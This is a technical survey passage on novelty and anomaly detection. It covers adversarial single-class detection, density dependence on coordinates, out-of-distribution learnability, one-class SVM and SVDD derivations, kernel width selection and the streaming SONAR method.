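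Steinwart, Hush and Scovel had used the measure a year earlier, in *Density Level Detection is Classification*, on 16 months of network traffic from one computer. They summarised each hour by twelve numbers between 0 and 1 and used a uniform reference distribution. A support vector machine trained to separate 4,000 hours of traffic from 10,000 reference points had a lower error than the standard one-class version at every level they tried. However, the error was calculated with random points as the anomalies. Both methods used such points for tuning, but only the winning method trained on them. The test had no labelled intrusions, so it measured how well each method finds the level set but could not establish whether that set would catch an attack.

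### A game against an adversary

An intruder, unlike a fault, tries to get past the detector. El-Yaniv and Nisenson modelled this as a game in *Optimal Single-Class Classification Strategies* (2006). There are finitely many possible events, and event i has a known probability p_i among normal inputs. The detector's designer chooses r_i, the probability of flagging event i, and must keep the false alarm rate, the sum of p_i r_i, at or below a tolerance δ. An adversary then chooses a distribution Q from a permitted set, which gives event i probability q_i. The detection rate is the sum of q_i r_i, and the designer wants the highest rate that holds against every permitted Q. A deterministic detector has every r_i equal to 0 or 1.

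El-Yaniv and Nisenson (2010), in *On the Foundations of Adversarial Single-Class Classification*, compare this to investing a sum δ. Event i costs p_i and pays q_i, so the designer wants the events with the highest ratio q_i/p_i but has to buy before the adversary sets the payouts. A counterexample from the 2006 paper, with a tolerance of 0.1 and only one permitted Q, shows that buying the cheapest events, those that are rarest among normal inputs, can be the wrong choice.

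| Event | Normal probability | Novel probability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 1.14 |

A deterministic detector can flag event 1 or event 2, but not both, because together they would produce a false alarm rate of 15%. Flagging event 1, the rarest, catches 1% of novel inputs, while flagging event 2 catches 2%. Event 3 has the best ratio of novel inputs caught to false alarms, but it is far too common to flag every time. A randomised detector could flag it 11.8% of the time, which would reach the maximum tolerated false alarm rate and catch 11.4% of novel inputs.

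The example resembles an intruder who has watched legitimate users and mostly does what they do most often. Rejecting rare events is a poor defence against such an intruder. El-Yaniv and Nisenson proved that it is the best deterministic strategy in the worst case if the set of permitted distributions satisfies two symmetry conditions:

- Suppose event j is rarer than event k among normal inputs, but some permitted Q makes j less likely than k. Then another permitted distribution changes only those two events, making j at least as likely as k was and k no more likely than j was.
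- If two events are equally common among normal inputs, the adversary may swap their probabilities.

The proof uses an exchange argument. Suppose a detector flags event k but accepts the rarer event j. Flagging j instead of k lowers the false alarm rate. It could also lower the detection rate against some Q that favours k, but the adversary could then have used the altered distribution, against which the original detector did no better than the new one does against Q. The exchange therefore never lowers the worst-case detection rate, and repeating it produces a detector that flags the rarest events first. The argument fails in the counterexample because the adversary cannot use the altered distribution.

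A strategy can be optimal in the worst case and still detect nothing. An adversary who may choose any distribution Q of novel inputs satisfies both conditions. If the adversary also knows the detector's rule, it can put all of Q on one event that the detector accepts. The detector must accept some event, because flagging everything would give a false alarm rate of 100%. Every deterministic detector therefore has a detection rate of zero against this adversary, and rejecting rare events is optimal only because no other deterministic rule does better than accepting everything.

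Randomising helps a little. The adversary now picks the event with the lowest probability of being flagged. That probability cannot exceed the tolerance δ, because the average over normal inputs cannot. The designer does best to flag every event with probability δ, except events that never occur normally, which can always be flagged without adding false alarms. With a tolerance of 0.1, this detector flags 10% of normal inputs and 10% of novel ones.

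To do better, the designer needs some limit on the adversary. According to El-Yaniv and Nisenson, limiting the choice of Q improves the best guarantee, but limiting what the adversary knows does not. They require Q to lie at least a distance Λ from P, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of q_i log₂(q_i/p_i). A distribution that puts all its probability on event i has distance log₂(1/p_i), which is small if the event is common. The requirement therefore stops the adversary from putting all of Q's probability on common events. They show that a linear program then gives the best randomised detector.

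In the three-event example, putting everything on event 3 gives the adversary a distance of only 0.23 bits. Setting Λ to one bit rules this out, but the adversary can still put everything on event 1 or event 2. A deterministic detector has to accept one of those, so its guaranteed detection rate is still zero. The best randomised detector flags event 1 about 73% of the time, event 2 about 62% of the time and event 3 never. Its false alarm rate is 10%, and it catches at least 34% of novel inputs, whatever the adversary does within the limit.

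El-Yaniv and Nisenson found a similar pattern in simulations with 50 events and a tolerance of 0.05. Both kinds of detector were ineffective when Λ was small. As Λ grew, the randomised detector missed far fewer novel inputs in the worst case than the deterministic one, but this gap closed once Λ was large enough.

These guarantees are averages over the detector's random choices, so an intruder who can keep trying will probably get through. They also depend on Λ, which cannot be estimated from normal data. If an intruder replays a recording of a legitimate session, the distance between the intruder's inputs and P may be almost zero.

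### Density depends on the coordinates

"Rare" has a clear meaning for a finite list of events because each event has a probability. For a continuous measurement, the usual substitute is probability density, which depends on how the measurement is recorded.

Suppose again that normal inputs have density 2x between 0 and 1, so the least dense 1% are those below 0.1. If we record y = x² instead of x, the density becomes uniform, because the probability that y is below t is the probability that x is below √t, which is t. Those same inputs now lie below y = 0.01 and still make up 1% of the total, but their density is no different from the rest. In general, an increasing change of coordinates divides the density by the local rate of stretching, which here gives 2x/2x = 1. Similar choices arise in practice. For example, a wind farm could record the speed of the wind or its power, which varies with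 the cube of the speed.

Le Lan and Dinh prove that if P has positive density throughout a convex region, then for any continuous score that stays above some positive constant, an invertible change of coordinates exists that makes the density at each input equal to that score. A perfect density model can therefore rank inputs in any order, depending on the representation. Requiring the data to keep a given distribution does not solve the problem, because in two or more dimensions a change of coordinates can still swap the densities of a typical input and an outlier.

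Their example with coloured pixels is simpler. Most pixels in the image are nearly black, and a few are white. The white pixels occupy a range of colours a thousand times smaller than the black ones, so their probability density is just as high. A density-based detector would flag neither, but would flag a particular dark grey. The same problem arises in text, where the probability of a passage can depend on how a tokenizer splits it.

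Fixing the features removes some of the difficulty, because the density is then a definite function and its level set is a definite region. Changing units still leaves the least dense inputs the least dense, because a linear change of coordinates divides the density by the same constant everywhere. Only nonlinear changes can reorder them. Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge that people rarely design features to obscure anomalies.

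But fixing the features does not explain why novel inputs should be spread roughly uniformly across those particular features. Le Lan and Dinh point out that the objection still applies to a small set of learned features containing only relevant information, since one could stretch or squeeze those features too. Two neural networks could therefore encode the same information about an image and still yield detectors that flag different images.

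The dependence comes from the choice of reference distribution μ. If the designer converts μ to the new coordinates along with P, their ratio h does not change. In the example, a uniform reference in x has density 1/(2√y) in y. The ratio is then 2√y, which equals 2x as before, and the detector flags the same inputs. The flagged inputs change only if the designer assumes a new uniform reference in y. Choosing features and then rejecting low-density inputs is therefore an indirect way to choose μ, and its success depends on how well that choice matches the novel inputs.

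The objection also matters less if novel inputs occur only where normal ones never do, because a region with zero density keeps it under any smooth invertible change of coordinates. Le Lan and Dinh doubt that this separation is reliable, since even slight Gaussian noise in images makes the density positive everywhere.

### When detection can be learned

Even a designer who knows what kinds of novel input to expect has only a finite sample from P. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues asked when such a sample is enough. They consider a collection of possible pairs (P, Q). An algorithm sees n samples from P and must choose a detector from a given set. Detection is learnable if the algorithm's expected error is within ε(n) of the lowest error of any detector in the set, for every pair in the collection, where ε(n) shrinks to zero as n grows.

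Overlap between P and Q is the first obstacle. Let α be the share of test inputs that are novel. A detector's error is (1 − α) times its false alarm rate plus α times its miss rate. The algorithm can't estimate α from normal data, so it has to choose one detector for all values of α. If P and Q are identical, for example, accepting everything is best when α is 1% and flagging everything is best when α is 99%. No single detector is close to the best in both cases. Fang and colleagues use this argument to prove that detection is not learnable when all pairs of P and Q are possible, except in trivial cases.

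A detector can fail this demanding standard and still be useful at a fixed false alarm rate. AUROC does not depend on α, but *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves a similar impossibility for it. For example, if two inputs, a and b, both occur normally, the best detector gives a the highest novelty score when all novel inputs are copies of a, and gives b the highest score when they are all copies of b. The normal data are the same in both cases, so a detector that learns only from them must use the same ranking for both, and one ranking cannot put both inputs first.

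Even if P and Q do not overlap, a sufficiently large fully connected network can learn the task without further assumptions only when the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 256³⁰⁷² possible values, so the result has little practical value. Fang and colleagues show that if only finitely many distributions P are possible, learning succeeds exactly when, for each P, a single detector is nearly optimal both for P and for every Q that might accompany it. They conclude that no single algorithm should be expected to work everywhere.

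*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) reaches a less pessimistic view by relaxing the definition of learnability so that the necessary sample size can depend on P. The stricter definition requires one size that is enough for every P in the collection.

| What the designer assumes | Learnable if the sample size can depend on P? | Learnable with one sample size for all P? |
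|---|---|---|
| P and Q do not overlap | No | No |
| A gap wider than a known distance τ separates them | Yes | Yes, if the normal region also has a known maximum width |
| No overlap, and P or Q has a density of known smoothness | Yes | Yes, if the normal region also has a known maximum width |
| No overlap, and the normal region is convex (two or more dimensions) | No | No |
| No overlap, the normal region is convex, and P has a density | Yes | No |

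If the gap is known, the detector can simply accept every input within τ of a training example. Novel inputs all lie further away than that, so the detector never accepts one, and its false alarm rate falls as the examples fill the normal region. Filling it can take very many examples. A ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 contains 10¹⁰ cells of width 0.1, and a detector may need examples in most of them if normal inputs are spread throughout the cube.

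The smoothness result gives a reason to reject low-density inputs without assuming that novel inputs are uniformly distributed. If P has a smooth density and does not overlap with Q, its density must fall gradually to zero at the edge of the region where novel inputs occur. The detector can estimate the density of P and accept only inputs in regions where it is clearly above zero.

For a convex region, the detector accepts the smallest convex shape containing the training examples. This shape also never includes a novel input. The detector fails, however, if most normal inputs lie exactly on the edge of a disc. The shape then touches the edge only at the finitely many training examples on it, so the detector flags nearly every new normal input on the edge. Requiring P to have a density rules out this case.

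Garov and Chaudhuri also disproved a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that detection would be learnable whenever the set of possible detectors was simple enough and always contained a perfect one. In their counterexample, each possible detector rejects a single number from 0 to 1 and accepts all the others. All the novel inputs equal the number that the perfect detector rejects, and a learner cannot tell from normal samples which number that is.

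The positive results still require information about Q. The gap τ depends on where the novel inputs are, so it cannot be determined from any amount of normal data alone. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical methods may work because real data and benchmarks have convenient properties of this kind. That is plausible for a detector trained on handwritten digits and tested on photographs. It is less plausible when the novel images show close relatives of the known classes, as in the hardest ImageNet test described earlier.

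### Learning from unlabelled data that contain novelties

Instead of assuming something about Q, a designer can sometimes collect evidence about it. Many systems record large numbers of unlabelled inputs, a few of which may be novel. Blanchard and colleagues showed how to use them. Suppose a share π of the unlabelled inputs come from Q and the rest from P, so their density is m(x) = (1 − π)p(x) + πq(x). Dividing by p(x) gives

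m(x)/p(x) = (1 − π) + π·q(x)/p(x).

If π is above zero, the left side rises whenever q(x)/p(x) does, so the two ratios rank inputs in the same order. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a detector that thresholds either ratio catches as many novelties as any detector can at the same false alarm rate. The designer can train an ordinary two-class classifier to separate the normal sample from the unlabelled one and set its threshold to give the desired false alarm rate. The designer doesn't need to label the novelties, assume a form for Q, or know π.

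The method can detect novel inputs even where normal inputs are common. Suppose normal inputs have density 2x as before, novel inputs are uniform between 0.9 and 1, and the allowed false alarm rate is 10%. A low-density rule flags everything below 0.316 and catches none of the novel inputs. If 10% of the unlabelled inputs are novel, m(x)/p(x) is 0.9 below x = 0.9 and at least 1.4 above it. A classifier that learned this ratio perfectly would flag inputs between 0.9 and 0.954 and catch 54% of the novel ones, the most any detector could catch at that false alarm rate.

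Rare novelties make the method much less reliable. Blanchard and colleagues prove a bound in which any error in separating the two samples can grow by a factor of 1/π, where π is the share of unlabelled inputs that are novel. If that share is 1%, the factor is 100. If there are no novelties at all, the two samples come from the same distribution and the classifier does no better than chance. To guard against this, Blanchard and colleagues add a small share of uniformly distributed artificial points to the unlabelled data. The classifier then learns the familiar level set when there are no real novelties, and real novelties outweigh the artificial points when there are enough of them.

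The unlabelled data also give a lower bound on how common novelties are. If a detector flags 5% of unlabelled inputs and 1% of normal ones, then at least 4% of the unlabelled inputs are novel, apart from sampling error. But Blanchard and colleagues prove that no useful upper bound holds for every continuous P and every Q, because novel inputs can be arbitrarily hard to tell from normal ones. A designer can therefore find evidence of novelties in such data, but can't rule them out from the data alone.

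The method assumes that the normal inputs in both samples come from the same P. If turbine readings drift between the two collection periods, the classifier will learn to flag the drift. The classifier also adapts only to the novelties in the unlabelled sample. To detect a kind of input that first appears after training, the designer must still assume where it will fall.

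## Learning the boundary with support vectors

The one-class support vector machine (one-class SVM) learns a boundary around the normal data without first estimating their density. In *Support Vector Method for Novelty Detection*, Schölkopf, Williamson and colleagues (2000) let the user choose in advance what share ν of normal inputs the boundary should leave out. Of the regions that leave out this share, the method selects the one that is smallest after a kernel has transformed the data. The kernel therefore encodes the assumption about where novel inputs fall.

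### Separating the data from the origin

A kernel k(x, y) measures how similar two inputs are. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel,

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/c),

which equals 1 when the inputs coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The width c controls how quickly it falls. Behind the kernel is a transformation Φ into a feature space, possibly with infinitely many dimensions, in which k(x, y) is the inner product of Φ(x) and Φ(y). An algorithm that needs only inner products can work in this space without ever computing Φ. A flat boundary there can be a curved, closed one among the original inputs.

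Every transformed input lies at distance 1 from the origin because k(x, x) = 1, and any two are less than 90 degrees apart because k(x, y) is always positive. The data therefore sit together on one part of a sphere, and some hyperplane separates them from the origin. The one-class SVM finds the hyperplane furthest from the origin with the data on its far side. This hyperplane cuts off a cap of the sphere, which is the acceptance region. The further the hyperplane is from the origin, the smaller the cap.

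Vapnik and Lerner had separated unlabelled data from the origin in this way in 1963, but they used only a linear boundary in the original coordinates and did not allow for outliers. Schölkopf and colleagues suspect that these two restrictions are why the idea went unused for more than three decades.

The hyperplane consists of the points where w·Φ(x) = ρ, and its distance from the origin, the margin, is ρ/‖w‖. To find it from n training points, the method solves

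minimise ½‖w‖² − ρ + (1/(νn)) Σ ξᵢ

subject to w·Φ(xᵢ) ≥ ρ − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0 for every i.

The constraint requires each training point to lie beyond the hyperplane, except for a slack ξᵢ that measures how far the point falls short. The sum penalizes the total shortfall. When ν is small, the penalty is large, so the boundary expands to include nearly every point. A larger ν reduces the penalty for leaving points out.

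The terms ½‖w‖² and −ρ together make the margin large. Without slack, their sum is ½‖w‖² − r‖w‖, where r is the margin. For a given r, the sum is lowest at ‖w‖ = r, where it equals −½r², so a larger margin gives a lower value. Without −ρ, the method could satisfy every constraint by setting w and ρ to zero.

### The dual and the decision function

Software usually solves an equivalent problem, the dual. To derive it, attach a multiplier αᵢ ≥ 0 to each constraint on a training point and βᵢ ≥ 0 to each requirement that ξᵢ ≥ 0:

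L = ½‖w‖² − ρ + (1/(νn)) Σ ξᵢ − Σ αᵢ(w·Φ(xᵢ) − ρ + ξᵢ) − Σ βᵢξᵢ

At the solution, the derivatives of L are zero, which gives three conditions:

- for w: w = Σ αᵢΦ(xᵢ)
- for ρ: Σ αᵢ = 1
- for ξᵢ: αᵢ = 1/(νn) − βᵢ, so αᵢ cannot exceed 1/(νn)

Substituting them back leaves

minimise ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢαⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) subject to 0 ≤ αᵢ ≤ 1/(νn) and Σ αᵢ = 1.

The transformation Φ has dropped out, leaving only the kernel. The dual spreads a total weight of 1 over the training points. The objective is lower when the weight goes to points that are unlike each other, so it tends to collect at the outskirts of the data. The points that receive some weight are the support vectors. The detector accepts a new input x if

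Σ αᵢ k(xᵢ, x) ≥ ρ,

so ρ minus this sum serves as a novelty score with its threshold at zero. Any training point whose weight is strictly between 0 and the cap of 1/(νn) lies exactly on the boundary, so its own weighted sum gives the value of ρ.

### The ν-property

The cap on the weights makes ν an upper bound on the share of training points outside the boundary and a lower bound on the share that are support vectors. A training point outside the boundary has positive slack, which forces βᵢ to zero and αᵢ up to the cap. Since the weights sum to 1, at most νn points can be at the cap, so at most νn can lie outside. And since no weight exceeds the cap, at least νn points must be support vectors for the weights to total 1. With 10,000 records and ν = 0.01, the cap is 1/100, so at most 100 records lie outside and at least 100 are support vectors.

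Schölkopf and colleagues prove this for any solution in which ρ is not zero. They also show that, for a continuous distribution and a suitable kernel, both shares approach ν as the sample grows. In small samples the gap can be wide, as in their tests on artificial two-dimensional data:

| Data | ν | Width c | Share outside | Share that are support vectors | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 0.5 | 0.5 | 43% | 54% | 0.84 |
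| Second set, with stray points in a corner | 0.5 | 0.5 | 47% | 59% | 0.70 |
| Second set | 0.1 | 0.5 | 3% | 24% | 0.62 |
| Second set | 0.5 | 0.1 | 38% | 65% | 0.48 |

With ν at 0.5, the stray points had almost no influence on the boundary. Lowering ν to 0.1 forced the method to account for them. Narrowing the kernel while keeping ν at 0.5 had the same effect, because the stray points looked like a meaningful group on the finer scale.

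Schölkopf and colleagues tested the detector on real data, using scanned handwritten digits from the US Postal Service. The collection's test set was notorious for badly cut out or mislabelled images, which they wanted the detector to find. They appended ten numbers to each image to encode its label, because a clearly written 7 labelled as a 1 would otherwise have looked ordinary. Most of the twenty images with the highest novelty scores were atypical or mislabelled. However, this was a search for outliers within the training data, and the paper reports no detection rate on new images.

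When ν = 1, every weight must equal 1/n, and the weighted sum becomes the Parzen estimate, a standard density estimate that places an equal bump on each training point. Smaller values of ν let the method drop most of the bumps and keep those near the boundary. The journal version, *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution* (Schölkopf, Platt and colleagues, 2001), became the usual reference for the method.

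### The smallest ball around the data

Tax and Duin (1999), in *Data Domain Description using Support Vectors*, instead enclosed the normal data in the smallest possible ball. They called the method SVDD and developed it further in *Support Vector Data Description* (Tax and Duin, 2004). If the ball has to contain every training point, the method chooses a centre a and radius R that minimise R² subject to ‖xᵢ − a‖² ≤ R² for every i.

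The smallest disc containing the four training points (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) has its centre at the origin and radius 1. Suppose a fifth point is added at (5, 0). It is 6 away from (−1, 0), so the radius must be at least 3, and a disc of radius 3 centred on (2, 0) contains all five points. The extra point has made the accepted area nine times as large. The detector now accepts (2, 2.5), for example, which is 2.5 away from the nearest training point.

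Tax and Duin therefore allow slack here too:

minimise R² + C Σ ξᵢ subject to ‖xᵢ − a‖² ≤ R² + ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0.

The dual again distributes a total weight of 1, now with a cap of C on each point:

maximise Σ αᵢ k(xᵢ, xᵢ) − Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢαⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) subject to 0 ≤ αᵢ ≤ C and Σ αᵢ = 1.

The centre is the weighted average of the training points. In the five-point example, (−1, 0) and (5, 0) each have a weight of one half and the other three points have a weight of zero, so the centre is at (2, 0).

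The cap limits how far a single point can pull the centre. Suppose the data contain 25 copies of each of the four original points and one point at (5, 0), and C is 0.2. The stray point gets a weight of 0.2 and the copies of (−1, 0) share the remaining 0.8, so the centre is at 0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.2 on the horizontal axis. The radius is 1.2, and the area is 1.44 times the original instead of nine times. The stray point lies outside the boundary but still shifts it slightly.

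### Corrections to the ball method

Years of practical use revealed cases that the original derivation did not cover. In *A Revisit to Support Vector Data Description*, Chang, Lee and Lin re-examined the derivation using convex optimisation, partly because users of their software had encountered one of these cases.

The original problem is not convex in R, since R and −R give the same value, and so a local solution is not guaranteed to be a global one. An earlier paper had made the problem convex by replacing R² with a non-negative variable. Chang and colleagues supplied the missing proof that the dual of this version has the same optimal value, so solving one solves the other.

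They also worked out what happens at extreme values of C. If C is below 1/n, the dual has no solution, because n weights of at most C cannot add up to 1. The original problem still has a solution, but the radius is zero, so the detector is useless: it flags every input except one that coincides with the average of the training data. The radius shrinks to zero because reducing R² by some amount adds at most nC times that amount to the slack penalty, and nC is below 1. If C is above 1, no training point can lie outside the boundary, because its weight would be C and the weights must add up to 1. The method then reduces to the version without slack.

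Between these extremes, the centre is unique but the radius may not be. Chang and colleagues give the example of training points at 1, −1, 2 and −2 with C = ½. Setting R² to 1 leaves two points outside with a slack of 3 each, for a total of 1 + ½ × 6 = 4. Setting R² to 4 encloses every point and also gives a total of 4. Both solutions are optimal, even though the first flags half of the training data and the second flags none. Their software uses the midpoint, R² = 2.5.

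### Why a Gaussian kernel makes the methods coincide

With a Gaussian kernel, k(xᵢ, xᵢ) is always 1, so the first sum in the SVDD dual equals the total weight, which is also 1. Maximising the dual objective therefore means minimising the double sum. With C = 1/(νn), this is the dual of the one-class SVM, so the ν-property also holds for SVDD.

The boundaries agree too. For any transformed input,

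‖Φ(x) − a‖² = 1 − 2a·Φ(x) + ‖a‖²,

so an input is close to the centre exactly when its inner product with the centre is large. In geometric terms, all the data lie on a sphere, and a ball and a half-space can cut the same cap from it.

The equivalence depends on the kernel. Without a transformation, SVDD accepts a ball, while the one-class SVM accepts an unbounded half-space, the defect that Scheirer and colleagues pointed out.

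### Kernel width

Schölkopf and colleagues argue that finding a region is easier than estimating a density. They also argue that it avoids density's dependence on coordinates, because changing the coordinates does not change the probability of a given region. But they acknowledge that the method looks for a region that is small in the feature space, and that the kernel determines what counts as small. The result therefore depends on the kernel, much as density depends on the coordinates in Le Lan and Dinh's account. For a Gaussian kernel, the main choice is its width.

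Suppose the normal data consist of two values, 0 and 4, and there is no slack. By symmetry, each value has a weight of one half at any kernel width. The detector therefore compares ½k(0, x) + ½k(4, x) with ρ, the value of this sum at either training point.

| Width c | ρ | Weighted sum at x = 0.1 | Weighted sum at x = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.495 (flag) | 0.018 (flag) |
| 4 | 0.509 | 0.510 (accept) | 0.368 (flag) |
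| 16 | 0.684 | 0.693 (accept) | 0.779 (accept) |

The narrowest kernel accepts almost nothing but the training values. The widest accepts everything from 0 to 4. The one in between treats 0 and 4 as two separate kinds of normal input. If 0 and 4 were two settings of a machine, a reading of 2 might be a fault or a setting that had not come up yet, and we could not tell which from the two normal values alone.

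Larger samples behave similarly at the extremes of kernel width. As the width shrinks, the similarity between different training points goes to zero, all the weights become equal, and every point becomes a support vector. The acceptance region breaks up into small islands, and new normal inputs fall between them. As the width grows, k(x, y) approaches 1 − ‖x − y‖²/c. Substituting this into the dual recovers the smallest-ball problem in the original space, up to a constant factor, so a very wide kernel would return the disc of radius 3 in the earlier example. Vert and Vert proved in 2005 that with a suitable width between these extremes for each sample size, the region approaches a level set of the density as the sample grows.

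Held-out normal data can reveal a kernel that is too narrow, because the detector flags too many of them. They are much less help with a kernel that is too wide, whose main fault is to accept novel inputs. Burnaev, Erofeev and Smolyakov (2017), in *Model Selection for Anomaly Detection*, point out that ordinary cross-validation needs examples of both classes for this reason. They compared several substitutes:

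- Choose the width that brings the share of support vectors closest to ν.
- Scatter artificial anomalies uniformly around the data and choose the width with the lowest combined error, as in the two-class reduction of Steinwart and colleagues. A variant also generates artificial normal points by interpolating between real ones.
- Choose the width from statistics of the kernel values alone, such as the ratio of their mean to their variance.

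On 96 data sets, the criteria that used artificial anomalies and measured the combined error did better than those based on the share of support vectors or on kernel statistics. The comparison favoured them because the anomalies in the test data were also drawn from a uniform distribution. In a smaller simulation with Gaussian anomalies, uniform artificial anomalies still gave a reasonable width. Burnaev and colleagues also found that the error usually changed little over a range of widths, so the width need not be exact.

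Two further rules choose the width without using real or artificial anomalies. *The Mean and Median Criterion for Automatic Kernel Bandwidth Selection* (Chaudhuri, Kakde and colleagues, 2017) presents one. *The Trace Criterion for Kernel Bandwidth Selection for Support Vector Data Description* (Chaudhuri, Sadek and colleagues, 2018) presents the other, which is based on how well a few dimensions can summarise the matrix of similarities.

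Many users keep the default width. *Unsupervised Machine Learning for Detecting Structural Anomalies in European Regional Statistics* (2026) does this and sets ν to 0.05, the expected share of anomalous regions. The training data contain the anomalies, so ν is a guess at how many there are, and the detector will flag roughly that share even if the guess is wrong. However, the study calls a region anomalous only if at least three of its five methods agree.

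The one-class SVM can perform badly with default settings. In *Decomposing one-class support vector machine into an ensemble*, Hayashi, Cimr and colleagues (2026) ran it with these settings on 27 data sets, treating first the smaller class and then the larger one as normal. On a set of scanned digits, the AUROC was 0.976 with the smaller class as normal and 0.216 with the larger one. A value that far below 0.5 means the SVM generally scored novel digits as more normal than the normal ones. The AUROC rose to 0.909 when they kept the kernel but scored each image only by its most similar point among 1,000 selected training points, so the similarities evidently contained the information needed to detect the novel digits. A likely explanation is that the larger class was varied and the kernel wide, so the weighted sum was highest in the middle of the data, where the novel digits happened to lie.

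Methods such as Deep SVDD train a neural network to produce the features instead of relying on a fixed kernel.

### What the error bounds cover

Support vector methods come with bounds on their errors on new data, but these bounds cover only false alarms. Tax and Duin use a leave-one-out argument. Removing a training point that is not a support vector does not change the boundary, so a detector trained without that point would still accept it. Only support vectors can become errors when left out, so their share of the training data gives an estimate of the false alarm rate, typically a cautious one. In the third row of the table of artificial data, the estimate would be 24%, although only 3% of the training points lay outside the boundary.

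Schölkopf and colleagues bound the probability that a new normal input falls outside a slightly enlarged version of the learned region. The bound tightens with more training data, a larger margin and less slack. It does not apply to the learned boundary itself, and they consider it premature to draw specific practical advice from it.

Neither result involves the distribution of novel inputs, so neither limits how many of them the detector will accept.

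### Computing cost

Solving the dual requires the similarity of every pair of training points. For 10,000 records that is 100 million numbers, or 800 megabytes at eight bytes each, and a million records would take 8 terabytes. General-purpose solvers take time proportional to n³ in the worst case, so doubling the data can multiply the time by eight. Specialised solvers avoid storing the whole matrix but still have to compute much of it. Scoring also slows as the training set grows, because the detector compares each new input with every support vector, and by the ν-property there are at least νn of them.

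Hayashi and colleagues propose skipping the optimisation. A one-class SVM trained on a single point has only one possible weight, so its score is the similarity to that point. They train one such model per training point and add up the scores, which is equivalent to a Parzen density estimate. When the smaller class was treated as normal, the results were close to those of the full one-class SVM on most data sets. This is partly to be expected, since the default ν of 0.5 in their software makes at least half of the points support vectors.

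To speed up scoring, they also tried keeping only the points least similar to the average of the data, reasoning that support vectors are the most abnormal training points. This shortcut is less dependable. On a set of pen-written digits, the AUROC fell from 0.990 for the full method to 0.402 with 200 points. Points far from the average are not always near the boundary, especially if the normal data form several clusters.

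### SONAR: learning from a stream

The computational demands are hardest to meet on small networked devices, which receive a continuous stream of traffic and cannot store it. Their normal traffic also changes over time. *An Efficient Variant of One-Class SVM with Lifelong Online Learning Guarantees* (Suk and Kpotufe, December 2025) introduced SONAR, which processes each record once, updates the boundary and discards the record.

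SONAR first replaces the kernel's feature space with one of moderate size. It draws random frequencies from a distribution that matches the kernel and represents each input x by the sines and cosines of x at those frequencies. The inner product of two such lists, z(x) and z(y), is close to k(x, y). The model is then a single vector w and a threshold ρ, however many records have gone by. It minimises

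½(‖w‖² + ρ²) − λρ + the average of max(0, ρ − w·z(x)),

where λ plays the role of ν. The important addition to the one-class SVM is the term ½ρ². It makes the objective strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards at least at some fixed rate in every direction, and this lets simple step-by-step updates approach the minimum quickly.

Let η be the step size, which shrinks as 1/t, and let Z be 1 if the current model flags the record and 0 if it accepts it. Each update is

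w ← (1 − η)w + ηZ·z(x)

ρ ← (1 − η)ρ + η(λ − Z)

When the model accepts a record, w and ρ shrink by the same factor, which leaves the boundary in place. Then ρ rises by ηλ, which tightens the boundary slightly. When the model flags a record, w turns towards it and ρ falls, so the region expands to include similar inputs. The rule treats every record as normal. Suk and Kpotufe kept the labelled anomalies out of training in their experiments on real data, but a deployed detector would have no labels to show which records to leave out.

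### SONAR's guarantees

Suk and Kpotufe prove that the exact minimiser has a false alarm rate below λ and a margin at least as large as that of the one-class SVM without slack. The model that SONAR reaches after T records nearly achieves both. If the user lowers the threshold by a small fraction ε, the false alarm rate is at most λ with high probability, once T/log T exceeds a multiple of 1/(ελ)², which is one million when λ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1. The experiments on artificial data used at most 20,000 records from any one distribution, so the good results there do not follow from the guarantee.

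Suk and Kpotufe present the larger margin as a guarantee about missed anomalies, since a larger margin generally means a smaller acceptance region. A larger margin helps only with anomalies near the boundary, and they leave direct bounds on the detection rate to future work. They also show in an appendix that the ordinary one-class SVM with slack has an exact solution with the same two properties. SONAR gets close to its solution faster, and each update takes little time and memory. Both depend on the number of random features, not on the number of records seen, whereas solving the ordinary problem afresh at every step would take time of order T⁴ in total.

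When the distribution of normal data changes, the old model may still be useful. Suk and Kpotufe show that soon after a change, the false alarm rate is no higher than the old model would have on the new data if its threshold were raised slightly. Later, the usual guarantee applies. For more drastic changes, they add SONARC, which runs several copies of SONAR that restart at different intervals. If the main model and a recently restarted copy disagree by more than chance would explain, the whole procedure restarts.

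### Experiments with SONAR

In simulations with two clusters of normal data, SONAR and a step-by-step version of the one-class SVM performed about equally well when the clusters did not move. When the clusters moved three times, SONAR raised fewer false alarms in the later phases. With nine moves to random positions, SONARC detected 8.85 changes on average and performed nearly as well as a version that was given the times of the changes, while SONAR without restarts did worse. In another test, the normal data shifted within the same disc, so the correct boundary did not change. A standard change detector triggered a restart, but SONARC did not.

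The results on real data are more mixed. On sensor data from a water circulation rig, with λ set to 0.5%, SONARC flagged 0.07% of normal records as they arrived and caught 45% of the anomalies. However, Suk and Kpotufe had tuned its sensitivity on the same stream, choosing the largest restart threshold that produced at least one restart. When they applied SONAR's final model to the whole data set, it caught 73% of the anomalies but flagged 38% of the normal records, 76 times the target. The bound holds for data from a single fixed distribution, and a model fitted to the end of a changing stream may not suit its beginning.

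The other data set records network traffic from household devices, some of it from malware that researchers ran on purpose. With λ at 10%, SONAR raised fewer false alarms than the one-class SVM but also missed more of the malicious traffic. A tighter acceptance region should instead raise more false alarms and miss less of the malicious traffic.

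## Learning the boundary with neural networks

A kernel relies on the distances between inputs, and distances between raw images are a poor guide to novelty. For example, if a row of pixels alternates between black (0) and white (1), shifting the pattern sideways by one pixel changes every value by 1, even though the row looks the same to a person. A uniform grey row differs from the original by only 0.5 at each pixel, so it is half as far away as the shifted stripes. Distances based on word counts have a similar problem. "The pump has stopped" differs by one word from "The pump has started", but shares only "the" with "The motor no longer runs".

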